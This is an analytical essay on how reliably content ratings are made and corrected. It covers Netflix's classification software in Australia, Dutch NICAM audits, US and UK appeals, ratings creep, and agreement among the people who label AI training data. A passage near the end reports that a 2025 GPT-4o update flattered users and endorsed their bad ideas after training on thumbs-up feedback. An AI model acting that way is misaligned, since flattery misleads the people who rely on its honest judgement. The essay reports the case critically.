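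Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both judges kept their usual mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Netflix rated 59% of the titles M and the Board 52%, so they would both choose M by chance about 30% of the time (0.59 × 0.52). Doing the same for the other ratings and adding the results gives a pₑ of 0.388. Kappa is then (0.742 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388), or 0.58. The software that rated everything M would have a kappa of 0.

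A popular scale from 1977 labels a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, but the paper that introduced the scale calls its divisions arbitrary. It makes more sense to compare a kappa with one from a similar task.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, although confusing G with MA 15+ is a much bigger mistake than confusing G with PG. For ordered categories like these, weighted kappa takes account of how far apart the ratings are:

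κ_w = 1 − (average distance observed) / (average distance expected by chance)

All 17 disagreements in the Australian sample were by one level. The average distance was 17/66, or 0.26 levels, against 0.78 expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.67. Some researchers square the distances, so that a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Squaring raises the kappa to 0.78 for the same ratings, so a weighted kappa means little unless its author states the weights.

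### How 74% became 94%

The communications department and Netflix had agreed that the software's ratings should be "broadly consistent" with the Board's. A rating one level higher than the Board's could count as consistent if the film was borderline, but a lower rating never could, because it wouldn't protect viewers enough. Netflix had rated 13 titles one level too high and four one level too low. Counting all 13 as consistent raises the number of successes from 49 to 62, or 94% of the titles.

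There is a good argument for treating ratings that are too low differently from ratings that are too high. Netflix gave *First Match* an M, which is only advice, while the Board gave it an MA 15+ for strong language and violence. A parent who trusts the M might let a 12-year-old watch it. Netflix also gave a David Attenborough series a PG because of "predatory animal behaviour", but the Board thought a G was enough, so a parent who trusts the PG might watch it with the children when they don't need to.

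The combined figure rewards software for being too strict. Rating everything M would have scored 77%, because the Board rated 34 titles M and 17 PG. Software that rated every title exactly one level too high could score 100% if the Board accepted that all of them were borderline.

The borderline condition should prevent this, but it excluded none of the 13. Only one of them, *Chasing Perfection*, failed the test of broad consistency, because Netflix had warned of violence in a series that has none. Two titles with the right rating also failed because of false warnings. These three titles and the four low ratings left 59 of the 66 broadly consistent, or 89%.

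Ratings that are too strict also cause problems. Parents who keep finding harmless programmes rated PG may stop paying attention to the rating. Netflix also gave three of the 13 titles an MA 15+, which carries legal limits, when the Board thought an M was enough. A department that is more concerned about lenient ratings can say so and still publish both error rates, which here were 20% for ratings that were too high and 6% for ratings that were too low.

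The second figure is also uncertain because the sample contained only four low ratings. The true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 15%, or roughly 50 to 300 of the year's 2,027 decisions.

### A fall that the headline missed

The government had tested the software before approving it for permanent use. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes two rounds of audits. In the first, officials audited 119 titles, mostly chosen to find faults, and Netflix adjusted the software. They then audited 127 titles chosen at random from late 2017. Netflix's rating matched the Board's on 117 of these, was one level higher on five and was one level lower on five.

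| | Pilot (127 titles) | 2018 decisions (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 92% | 74% |
| One level higher | 4% | 20% |
| One level lower | 4% | 6% |
| Same or one level higher | 96% | 94% |
| Broadly consistent | 93% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The department suggested that broad consistency might have fallen from 93% to 89% because the second sample was much smaller. Chance could easily explain that drop, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in exact matches from 92% to 74%. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would happen by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. Most of the new errors were decisions that were too strict, which don't count as errors in the broad consistency figure.

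Netflix's software may have become more cautious, but the check had also changed. In the pilot, trained officials watched the titles and recommended ratings. The Board received their reports, could watch the film itself, and decided whether Netflix's rating agreed with its own. In the second check, Board members watched every title. People may be readier to accept a rating when they have read a report than when they have just watched the film, so the pilot may have missed some errors of the kind the second check found.

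Neither check measured how often two separate panels of Board members would agree, though according to both reports, members sometimes split over a film. Software that matches the Board's ratings on 74% of titles is nearly as good as a second panel if two panels would match on only 80%, but much worse if they would match on 98%. The Board could have measured this agreement by having a second panel rate about 30 of the titles without seeing the first panel's decisions.

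To keep its members consistent, the Classification Board updates its practice manual every year, and members present recent decisions to each other with excerpts from the films, according to its annual report for 2023–24. The deputy director and then the director review every draft decision. These steps probably help, but when the director corrects a draft before it becomes official, that also removes the evidence that two people disagreed.

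### Disagreeing about a comma

The 20% comes from the Board's power to revoke the software's decisions. It revoked 53 of the 66 and left 13 as they were. In 36 cases the Board agreed with the rating and only wanted different consumer advice, the short line that tells viewers what a film contains.

Some of these changes were useful. For the film *The Pink Mirror*, the Board replaced "crude humour" with "sexual references". Others are hard to understand. Netflix's advice for both *Papa the Great* and *Dukhtar* was "Violence Mature Themes", and the Board's was "Mature themes and violence", yet the Board let the decision on *Papa the Great* stand and revoked the one on *Dukhtar*. Perhaps this was a clerical error, but software can't learn a standard from corrections like these.

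A reform in March 2024 was supposed to reduce revocations over minor differences. In a later submission to the government, *Modernising Australia’s Classification Scheme*, Netflix complained that the Board was still changing "Coarse language, nudity" to "Coarse language and nudity", and had changed "Strong Horror Themes" to "Strong horror themes". Netflix has an interest in lighter supervision, but a change in capitalization is unlikely to affect which film a viewer chooses.

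The Australian Classification Board's figures partly support the complaint. In 2023–24 it checked 54 of Netflix's decisions and revoked 40, 25 of them only because of the advice. The following year it thoroughly checked 46 and revoked 32, 22 of them only because of the advice. In both years, nearly half of the titles it checked had the right rating but the wrong advice.

The Board changed the rating itself on 15 of the 54 titles in the first year and 10 of the 46 in the second. It also chose which titles to check, looking for decisions that seemed wrong, had drawn complaints or involved subjects such as suicide. Bad ratings should be more common among those titles than among Netflix's titles overall, so these revocations don't show that most of Netflix's ratings are bad.

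Checks like these are a sensible way to find and correct mistakes, but they can't show how common mistakes are or whether the software is improving. Netflix's submission reports that a review of the second half of 2023 found only one title that wasn't broadly consistent, but it doesn't give the number of titles the Board assessed. Adding a small random sample every year to the targeted checks would give a far better idea of how well the software performs.

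### Tests and audits in the Netherlands

NICAM tests its coders every year and audits a sample of their ratings of real productions. In both cases, it compares the coders' ratings with a reference rating, which it treats as correct.

Mulder and colleagues report that 74% of coders passed the test in 2015, 63% in 2016, 85% in 2017 and 77% in 2018. Coders who fail have to resit it. The evaluators were reassured that most coders classify correctly. Still, more than a third failed in 2016, and their ratings were already appearing on television and in cinemas.

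Pass rates are also hard to compare from year to year. Coders may have improved between 2016 and 2017, or NICAM may have set an easier test. Including the same few clips every year, without telling coders the answers, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The audits are more informative because they cover coders' ordinary work. In them, 86% to 92% of television ratings were correct, but only 67% to 89% of ratings for video on demand were. Mulder and colleagues concluded that correctness was high. They also reported the Dutch Media Authority's less favorable view that the results fluctuated and that correctness was falling for cinema and television.

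These figures measure agreement with NICAM, so two coders will usually agree with each other less often. If each has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the other, both will be correct 81% of the time. If each has a 67% chance, both will be correct 45% of the time. They may also sometimes agree by making the same mistake.

In 2019 NICAM and the Media Authority agreed on a random sample of 180 titles. If 90% of the ratings in such a sample are correct, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is good enough to show whether the system as a whole works. But if the sample were divided equally between cinema, television and video on demand, the margin for each would be nearly eight points, and a fall in correct television ratings from 92% to 86% could be due to chance.

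### How often AI raters agree

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group of raters, who had not taken the first group's screening test, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters for the Helpful and Harmless dataset on only about 63% of comparisons.

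The 73% is less impressive than Netflix's 74% because raters choosing between two answers will agree half the time by chance. It corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, against 0.58 for Netflix. Anthropic's 63% corresponds to 0.26.

More expertise doesn't necessarily bring more agreement. For *GDPval*, a 2025 test of how well AI models do professional work, OpenAI asked experienced people to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without telling them whether a person or a model had produced each piece. The experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. An AI judge agreed with them about 66% of the time, only about five percentage points below the rate among the experts themselves.

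Judges agree more on some safety labels than on others. Seungju Han, Kavel Rao, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues had three people label each item in the test set for *WildGuard* (2024), a system that detects harmful requests and answers. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two judges, was 0.72 for whether a model had refused a request, 0.55 for whether the request was harmful and 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful. A refusal is usually visible in the text, like an F-word in a script, while harm depends on who is reading and what they might do next.

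Raw agreement is especially misleading for safety labels because most answers are harmless. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers and each flags five as dangerous, but only two answers are flagged by both. Raw agreement is 94%, because they agree on those two and on the 92 that neither flagged. Kappa is only 0.37. Each rater also missed three of the five answers the other flagged, which should worry a developer who wants to catch dangerous answers even more.

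### Why judges disagree

A low agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. The InstructGPT raters' 73% could mean that every comparison had a right answer and each rater missed it 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). It could also mean that the raters never made a mistake, but 54% of the comparisons divided them evenly because their tastes or values differed. Mistakes and differences in taste or values probably both contributed.

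The two explanations call for different remedies. If raters make independent mistakes 16% of the time, taking the majority verdict of five will reduce the error rate to about 3%. If they disagree because of their values, more raters will only measure the split more precisely.

Asking the same people again is one way to tell these apart. Suppose a woman wants help writing a letter to end all contact with her mother. Answer A is the letter, while answer B suggests that she talk to her mother first. Of 100 raters, 60 choose A. A month later, the developer shows the raters the same two answers.

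When 100 raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, asking them again helps show whether they are unsure or firmly disagree. If all of them are unsure and each has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, only about 52% will repeat their first choice (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60 firmly believe in respecting the woman's decision and 40 firmly believe in trying to save the relationship, nearly all of them will repeat it.

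Raters who change their minds may be careless, or they may have thought hard about two answers that are almost equally good. The developer can check by including some comparisons in which one answer is obviously better, such as a question about the capital of Peru where one answer names Lima and the other gives a recipe for lasagne. Conscientious raters will get these right and change their minds only when the answers are close in quality, so wrong choices are a sign of carelessness.

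Unclear guidelines are harder to spot, because a rater can misread a rule the same way every time. Some raters may have chosen A because the guidelines told them to be helpful, and others B because they were also told to consider the user's wellbeing. Both groups followed the rules and would make the same choices next month. Asking raters which rule they applied will often reveal the problem.

The developer can then clarify the rule, for example by telling raters to prefer the answer that writes the letter unless there are signs of danger, and repeat the comparison with new raters. If nearly all of them choose A, the old guidelines probably caused much of the inconsistency. But some of the new raters may still think B is better and have chosen A only because the rule requires it. To find out whether the moral disagreement remains, the developer has to ask them separately which answer they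 would have preferred without the rule.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang, Zhilin Wang, Jena Hwang and colleagues, examines datasets in which several people compared the same answers, and sorts their disagreements into ten causes in four broad groups. The groups are requests that didn't say enough about what the user wanted, differences over style, such as answer length, differences over whether the model should have refused, and errors. Most disagreements weren't errors, so a developer who treats them all as noise will throw away a lot of information about what people want.

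Only some of the remaining disagreement is moral. Two people can disagree about whether an answer should have three paragraphs or six without having different values, and a developer can often satisfy both by letting users choose. It is harder to satisfy both when they disagree about whether the model should write the letter at all.

### What disagreement does to a reward model

Random mistakes do the least damage. If everyone prefers answer B but each rater picks A by mistake 16% of the time, the formula given earlier puts B's score ln(0.84 / 0.16), or about 1.7, above A's. The mistakes narrow the gap, but with enough comparisons the reward model will still learn to score B higher.

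An unclear rule can produce a different kind of error. If half the raters think "be concise" means leaving out background and the other half think it means avoiding repetition, they may split evenly between a short answer and a fuller one. The reward model will then learn to give the two answers nearly equal scores, and training won't favour either length, even though the developer wrote the rule to get short answers.

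When people have firm and opposing views, the reward model learns the majority's preference. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models couldn't distinguish a unanimous choice from one that only a majority preferred. AI judges also consistently picked a winner even when people were split. Such a judge could mark down a model that asks the woman what she would like to do about her mother, because it didn't give the majority's favourite answer.

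Disagreement also makes it hard to tell how good a reward model is. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on about 72% of the time, which is about how often those raters agreed with each other. If the raters disagreed because they made random mistakes, a perfect reward model could have predicted 84% of their choices, so the models could have improved a lot. If the raters were instead evenly split on 54% of the comparisons and agreed on the rest, no model that made the same prediction for every rater could have done better than 73%.

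A developer can always raise the agreement rate by discarding every comparison on which raters differed. But the reward model then learns nothing directly about contested requests, and scores them based on whatever they have in common with the easy ones. Keeping each rater's choice avoids this. *Diverging Preferences* describes reward models that use such data to predict both the average opinion of an answer and how widely opinions vary. When the predicted spread is wide, a developer could have the system ask the user a question, or send the request to someone who can decide what the policy should be.

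## Handling appeals and complaints

A board publishes a single rating even when its examiners are closely divided, and a film-maker or a parent may think it is wrong. The board has to decide who can challenge a rating, who hears the case and how wrong the rating must be before it changes.

| System | Who can challenge a rating | Who decides | What changes the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA (US) | The film's producer or distributor | Mostly people from studios and cinema companies | A two-thirds vote that it is clearly wrong |
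| Video Appeals Committee (UK) | The company that submitted the video | An independent panel | A majority that disagrees with the BBFC |
| Classification Review Board (Australia) | The applicant, the minister or a person the decision aggrieves | An independent part-time board | A majority, deciding afresh |
| NICAM (Netherlands) | Anyone | NICAM's staff, then an independent committee | A finding that the coder misapplied the rules |

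### Appealing an American rating

Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its CARA rating, and only to ask for the next milder one. The producer of an NC-17 film can ask for an R but not a PG-13. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been rated R can't appeal.

The appeal fee is a tenth of what the film's rating cost, with a minimum of $250. The film-maker must appeal within 25 business days of getting the rating and at least 25 business days before the film's release, so a studio that finishes a film four weeks before release normally cannot appeal.

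At least nine members of the Appeals Board normally watch the whole film. Each side then has 15 minutes to speak and 10 to reply, and neither may mention how much money the rating could cost. The members question both sides, may discuss the case in private, and then vote by secret ballot.

Most members of the Appeals Board, which can overrule CARA's raters, work in the entertainment industry, unlike the raters. Each of the association's member studios names three representatives to the board, and up to eight cinema companies can each name three. The rules also allow a few outsiders who know what parents think. Members must stand aside if their own company has an interest in the film. But a studio executive who hears a rival's appeal this year may bring her own next year, which gives her a reason to be lenient. That is balanced to some degree by the interest studios and cinemas share in keeping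 parents' trust in the ratings.

Board members have to consider whether most American parents would want a less restrictive rating. They may vote to overturn a rating only if it is "clearly erroneous", meaning it clearly doesn't fit the standard for its category. If nine members vote, six must agree to overturn it. In October 2022 the board tied over the horror film *Infinity Pool*, according to the Classification and Rating Administration. The film's NC-17 rating therefore stood, even though half of those voting thought it was clearly wrong, if they followed the rules.

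By 2018 film-makers had appealed 428 of CARA's 29,791 ratings (1.4%), according to the MPAA. They won 165 times (39% of appeals and 0.6% of all ratings). Appeals have since become rarer, falling from an average of nearly nine a year in the half-century to 2018 to only five in CARA's list of press releases between February 2020 and August 2026. One of the five succeeded, but five cases are too few to show that the Appeals Board has become stricter.

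None of these percentages is an error rate. The Los Angeles Times reported that film-makers often appeal an R or NC-17 to reach a larger audience. They therefore have the most reason to challenge the ratings that reduce their audience the most. They may also avoid cases they expect to lose. So the 39% doesn't apply to the 29,363 ratings that nobody appealed.

### A success and a failure

The recent successful appeal was for Wes Anderson's comedy *Asteroid City*. CARA's raters gave it an R for "brief graphic nudity". Anderson and an executive from his distributor argued the appeal in April 2023, and the film got a PG-13, according to CARA (2023). The new rating description still begins with "brief graphic nudity" and adds smoking and some suggestive material. The Appeals Board presumably agreed with the raters about what the film contained but disagreed about how parents would react to it.

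CARA's announcement gives no reasons, and the rules require everyone on the Appeals Board to keep the proceedings confidential. Another director with a short nude scene knows that an appeal can succeed, but not which argument worked. A decision doesn't bind the raters in later cases, though Board members can ask their chair to tell the association that a rule needs a clearer interpretation.

In March 2024 the director Kevin Smith appealed against an R rating for *The 4:30 Movie*, his comedy about teenagers at the cinema, and lost. The film received the rating for sexual content, according to CARA (2024). In JoBlo's *Kevin Smith loses MPAA battle over The 4:30 Movie’s R rating*, Smith said the objection was to too much innuendo, but he thought the film had no more than an ordinary evening sitcom. He also said the other side had admitted that the rating was hard to decide and that they weren't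 fully committed to it.

That is only Smith's account, but if it is accurate, the raters' doubts would have hurt his case. When a film is on the border between PG-13 and R, parents could reasonably accept either, so neither rating is clearly wrong. CARA's test therefore makes it hard to overturn the ratings that judges disagree about most. Suppose each of nine members is as likely to prefer a PG-13 as an R. The film would get a PG-13 half the time if a simple majority were enough, but only about a quarter of the time if six votes were required. Requiring the R to be clearly wrong lowers the chance further.

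A high bar for overturning a rating is reasonable. If the Appeals Board replaced every borderline R with the rating it preferred, distributors would appeal much more often, and the parents on the ratings board would have less influence. But the high bar does not make borderline ratings more accurate.

Smith had more success with earlier films. According to *Kevin Smith Details Ratings Battle With MPA Over The 4:30 Movie*, he got *Clerks* and *Zack and Miri Make a Porno* reduced from NC-17 to R, and *Yoga Hosers* went from R to PG-13 after he merely announced that he would appeal. If this account is right, the official count of overturned ratings may leave out ratings that changed because a film-maker threatened to appeal.

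### When an appeal changes the guidelines

In Britain, the Video Appeals Committee hears appeals from companies that think the BBFC has treated a video too strictly. Two successful appeals had different effects on later decisions.

In the late 1990s the BBFC refused to give seven explicit sex videos an R18, the rating for videos that only licensed sex shops may sell. It argued that children might find the tapes at home and be harmed. The distributors appealed to the Video Appeals Committee, which accepted that some children would see the tapes but wasn't convinced that more than a small minority would be harmed or that the harm would be severe. It decided the tapes should get an R18. The BBFC asked the High Court to overturn that decision, but in May 2000 Mr Justice Hooper refused, ruling that the committee had been entitled to weigh the risk as it did.

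The BBFC then changed its guidelines to allow explicit consensual sex at R18. The ruling against it covered only seven tapes, but any distributor with a similar tape could have appealed with the same argument and would probably have won.

The other case was about *Manhunt 2*, a game in which the player escapes from an asylum and kills people in gruesome ways. The BBFC refused to classify it in June 2007 and rejected a toned-down version that October. Rockstar, the publisher, appealed, and in December the committee sided with it by four votes to three. The BBFC went to court again and won this time, because the judge found that the committee had misunderstood the legal test for harm. The committee reconsidered the case in March 2008 and still sided with Rockstar, so the BBFC gave the game an 18.

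This decision had much less effect on other products. The same rule about explicit sex applied to all seven tapes, while the *Manhunt 2* dispute concerned how one game presented violence. A panel with one different member might also have decided differently in December. A board should probably rewrite its guidelines when an appeal shows that a whole rule is wrong, but not when four of seven panel members disagree with it about a single game.

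### Australia's fresh decisions

Australia's Classification Review Board makes a fresh decision by majority and publishes its reasons. It doesn't have to find that the original rating was clearly wrong, so a borderline film has a better chance on appeal there than it would at CARA. But a second small panel can also replace the first one's judgement with its own, which may be no better.

A fresh decision can also be stricter than the original. In 2002 the Classification Board rated the French film *Baise-moi* R 18+. The attorney-general asked for a review, and the Review Board refused to classify the film, which took it out of cinemas. CARA's Appeals Board cannot make a rating stricter.

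More often, applicants want a looser rating. The Review Board's convenor recalled that the Classification Board had refused to classify the games *We Happy Few*, *Disco Elysium* and *RimWorld* because of drug use. The Review Board let all three go on sale to adults.

Australia's Classification Review Board conducted only two reviews in the year to June 2025 and changed neither rating, according to the Classification Board's annual report. Paramount challenged the MA 15+ rating for *Gladiator II*. Bernard Gaynor, a conservative activist, wanted restrictions on *Gender Queer*, a graphic memoir that anyone can buy but that is rated as not recommended for readers under 15.

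Gaynor had already lost one review and gone to the Federal Court. In 2024 the court found that the Review Board had misread many of the public's submissions, dismissing them as hostile to gay and transgender people when they weren't, and sent the case back. When it reconsidered the book, the Review Board had to deal with the objections it had dismissed, but it gave the book the same rating in April 2025.

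The Review Board's membership has since changed almost completely. The terms of its five remaining members ended on 5 December 2025, and six people took office the next day. Of the five, only Damien Power, now deputy convenor, stayed on, though another of the six had served before. All six terms run to the end of 2027. If applications continue at two a year, a member who sits on every case will hear about four in that time, which is little practice at applying the guidelines consistently.

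The Australian Government's *New appointments Classification Review Board* describes the reviews as a way to ensure that the Classification Board's decisions are robust and reflect community standards, but two reviews a year can do this for only two titles.

### Do few complaints mean good ratings?

The Review Board reported no complaints about its decisions in a year when a court sent one of those decisions back. The Netherlands has much better evidence on what complaints can show, because NICAM accepts complaints from anyone and also audits ratings at random.

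| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5,285 | 5,764 | 6,113 | 8,092 |
| Complaints | 276 | 212 | 197 | 251 |
| Ratings changed after complaints | 30 | 28 | 14 | 29 |
| Share of ratings changed | 0.57% | 0.49% | 0.23% | 0.36% |

Mulder and colleagues, who report these figures, count complaints among the signs of whether the system is valid. But in 2018 the random audits found errors in 7% of cinema ratings and in a higher share of television and video-on-demand ratings. If 7% of all that year's ratings were wrong, there were about 570 errors, roughly 20 times as many as complaints corrected. Some may have been too small for viewers to notice, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

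In 2015, the audit found that a third of video-on-demand ratings were wrong, but nobody complained about them. Cinema ratings drew 96 complaints that year, though the audit found no errors in them. Perhaps more people were watching films in cinemas, or cinema audiences were more likely to know where to complain. Mulder and colleagues attribute the later rise in complaints about video on demand to its growing audience. A company that used complaints to find its worst ratings in 2015 would have checked its cinema ratings and missed the errors in video on demand.

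Complaints also can't easily show that a rule is bad, because NICAM's staff check whether the coder followed the rules. If so, they explain the rules to the person who complained. If not, they ask the company to correct the rating within three working days. That settled 83 cases in four years. Companies that won't cooperate go before an independent complaints committee, which can warn them or fine them up to €75,000. The committee issued four warnings and 12 fines in the same period.

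A viewer who objects to the All Ages rating of the imaginary film about a controlling husband would therefore get an explanation of the questionnaire. NICAM wouldn't count the complaint as justified, so a low rate of successful complaints is very weak evidence of validity.

Something similar may have happened in 2004, when a Dutch parents' association named ten films that it said were rated too low. The responsible minister found no sign of inaccuracy, according to Steenmeijer (2004), in *Netherlands*. If she checked the films against Kijkwijzer's own rules, she answered a different objection from the one the parents made. But she acknowledged that complaints had greatly improved the system, and she wanted comparisons with other countries to find its weak spots.

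A sudden change in complaints can be more useful than their number. Under an agreement in force since 2019, NICAM's scientific committee has to consider whether the questionnaire is at fault if total or justified complaints rise by more than 20% in a year and an increase in ratings doesn't explain it. In 2018 total complaints rose by 27%, but ratings rose by 32%. The number of ratings that were changed after a complaint more than doubled, from 14 to 29, which would probably have led to a review if the agreement had already applied. With numbers this small, though, the rise in the rate could easily be chance.

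### Errors that nobody reports

Who complains also affects which errors a board corrects. Suppose CARA rates 1,000 films and makes 100 mistakes, 50 of them too strict and 50 too lenient. Distributors appeal against the strict ones and win 20 times. That leaves 80 mistakes, 50 of them too lenient and 30 too strict. The appeals have made the ratings more accurate overall but biased them towards leniency.

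Viewers can provide some balance, because parents are more likely to complain that a film was too strong for their child than that it was too mild. But they can complain only after somebody has seen the film. If a rating is too strict, a cautious family may skip the film and never find out that it would have been fine.

Complaints can also come from an unrepresentative minority, as they did with *The Woman in Black*. Boards should still investigate them, because one parent can spot a real mistake. But they shouldn't treat the number of complaints as a measure of public opinion about the rating, or a lack of complaints as approval.

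### Correcting the labels that train AI

A distributor has money at stake in a film's rating, but no outsider has a similar interest in a single label in an AI training set. Developers therefore have to find mistaken labels themselves or rely on raters to report their doubts.

OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room. These questions could reveal an unclear instruction early, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often a question led to a changed label.

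In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that people rating answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A rater with no medical training might give an answer about a rare heart condition a good score because it is clear and well organised. Google told TechCrunch that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. The notes could still be useful, but only if someone with the right knowledge reads them.

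The Guardian reported in September 2025 that some Gemini raters held meetings to settle conflicting scores. One of them said the more domineering person would bully the other into changing an answer. A meeting like that produces an agreed label without showing which rater was right. It would be safer to send both original scores to a third person who doesn't know who gave which.

After people had labelled the WildGuard test set, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each item too, then inspected those where it disagreed with the human label. This uses experts' time efficiently, much like the BBFC's practice of referring disagreements to senior staff. But the check misses any mistake that the raters and GPT-4 both make.

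An audit can find more of these shared mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of 2,500 difficult questions for AI models, had something close to a public appeals process. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, invited people to report faulty questions before finalising the set. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of their official answers.

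One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas. The test's makers later estimated that about 18% of the answers in these subjects were faulty. Even by that lower estimate, public reports had missed many errors, just as complaints did in the Netherlands.

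That was a test with published answers, so outsiders could check it. Developers rarely publish the judgements they use to train commercial models, and most of the evidence on correcting labels comes from public tests and datasets.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Chris Yuhao Liu, Liang Zeng, Yuzhen Xiao and colleagues describe relabelling on a much larger scale. They began with 40 million pairs of answers. People verified the preferences for some of them, and AI models used those judgments as a guide to check the rest. The researchers then trained their reward models on 26 million of the pairs. No team of people could have reviewed that many. But if the people who verified the first pairs shared a bias, the AI models could have spread it through the whole dataset.

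Users can also report bad answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-down button, but their feedback has its own bias. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

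Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users who tried it seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days later, once the flattery had become obvious. If the model had been only a little too agreeable, many users would probably have clicked thumbs-up and few would have complained.

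## Telling a changed standard from a slipping one

Parents are also unlikely to complain about a rating that loosens a little every year, because hardly anyone compares this year's PG-13 films with those of a decade ago. They may eventually feel that the films have become rougher, but a looser standard is only one possible reason for that.

Drift is a change over time in how judges rate the same material, and drift towards leniency is called ratings creep. When ratings seem to have become more lenient, examiners may have become laxer, or the public may have become more tolerant, in which case a board that tries to reflect public opinion should have followed. Or both may have stayed the same while film-makers made different films, or while the people measuring the content changed how they measured it. Finding out whether ratings creep has happened, and whether it is a fault, requires separating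 these causes.

### The Harvard study

In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health reported that American films contained more violence, sex and swearing than films with the same rating a decade earlier. They studied 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003, according to Esensten, in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. For the content of each film they relied on Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, the two review services that Price and colleagues later used to compare countries. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* lists where most of the increase came from:

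| Content | PG | PG-13 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Up | Up | No rise listed |
| Sex | Up | Up | Up |
| Profanity | No rise listed | Up | Up |

Thompson concluded that CARA's criteria had become less stringent. Jack Valenti, who still ran the studios' association, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society never changes. His example was *Midnight Cowboy*, which got an X in 1969 and won the Academy Award for best picture. He told Esensten that people were now less offended by things they had found grossly offensive in 1969.

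Valenti's argument doesn't contradict the findings. CARA's job is to predict what most parents would choose, so its ratings ought to loosen when parents' standards do. But Thompson and Yokota compared films with their ratings and didn't measure parents' views, and Valenti's evidence was one famous film. Neither side could show whether CARA had followed parents or gone further than they wanted.

Thompson also pointed out that a mother who remembers the PG-13 films of 1992 will misjudge those of 2003, even if Valenti was right about who was responsible for the change.

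### Two films about Santa Claus

Thompson illustrated the trend with pairs of films. The 1994 comedy *The Santa Clause* got a PG, but its 2002 sequel, which she considered more violent, got a G.

In *Ratings Creep?*, the film critic SDG argued that the two films didn't prove this. In the first film, Santa falls off a roof and apparently dies. The characters say "hell", joke about a spanking phone line and argue bitterly about the divorce. The sequel has some slapstick and a fight over a flying sleigh, but its rudest line is about going "pee-pee". Some newspapers reported that the original had less sex and profanity as well as less violence, but SDG doubted that Thompson had said so.

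The two of them were measuring different things. Someone who counts blows will find more violence in the sequel, while a parent may reasonably worry more about a 5-year-old watching Santa die in the first film. CARA's raters have to consider the whole film, so a PG for the first film and a G for the sequel could both have been right in either year.

SDG's more serious objection was to the scores. Screen It!'s reviewers acknowledged that they had become more careful about recording religious profanity after readers raised concerns. A film from 2003 could therefore get a higher profanity score than an identical one from the site's early days. That might explain part of the rise in profanity scores, though not the rise in violence scores. The services could have tested for this change by having their current reviewers score some early films again without seeing the old reviews.

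CARA's descriptions of films are an even less reliable measure. *Hollywood's Triumph and Parents' Loss* (2004) analysed the short descriptions that CARA attached to PG-13 films from 2000 to 2002 and found more adult content overall. But if CARA began to write fuller descriptions, the same method would find an increase even if neither the films nor the standard had changed.

CARA had also become stricter in some ways. *Big* and *Eight Men Out* each contain an F-word and were rated PG in the 1980s, which today's rules would not allow. Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* went from G to PG when its distributor re-released it. SDG still thought ratings creep was probably real, but considered Thompson's examples poor evidence for it.

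### Counting guns

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center avoided the problem with the review services by having coders watch the films. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* (Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer, 2010) covered 855 films, half of the 30 biggest hits from each year between 1950 and 2006. The researchers found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. Explicit violence that would once have earned an R increasingly got a PG-13, while only R films showed more explicit sex than films had before the ratings began.

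Thompson and Yokota had found more sex in PG and PG-13 films too. The two teams may differ on this because one sampled only hits, or because they used different measures. Both found more violence in PG-13 films, so that result is more solid.

The PG-13 films of 2001 to 2006 were more violent than the R films of 1977 to 1984. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA’s Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010) gives the example of *Mission: Impossible 2*, which got a PG-13 in 2000 though its violence was more explicit than that of *48 Hours*, an R film from 1982.

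PG-13 didn't exist until 1984, which weakens this comparison. A rater who thought *48 Hours* too strong for a PG had to give it an R, and might have chosen a PG-13 if she could, so part of the apparent creep could come from the new category. Some of the old films may also have got their R for sex or swearing. But the new category can't explain why violence within PG-13 kept rising for decades afterwards.

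Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013), in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, extended the sample to 945 films and counted shootings in those released since 1985. They divided each film into five-minute segments and noted every segment in which someone shot a living target. The coders weren't told a film's year or rating, and their agreement was very high, at 0.91 on a scale that allows for chance. (They could presumably guess the decade from the cars and haircuts.)

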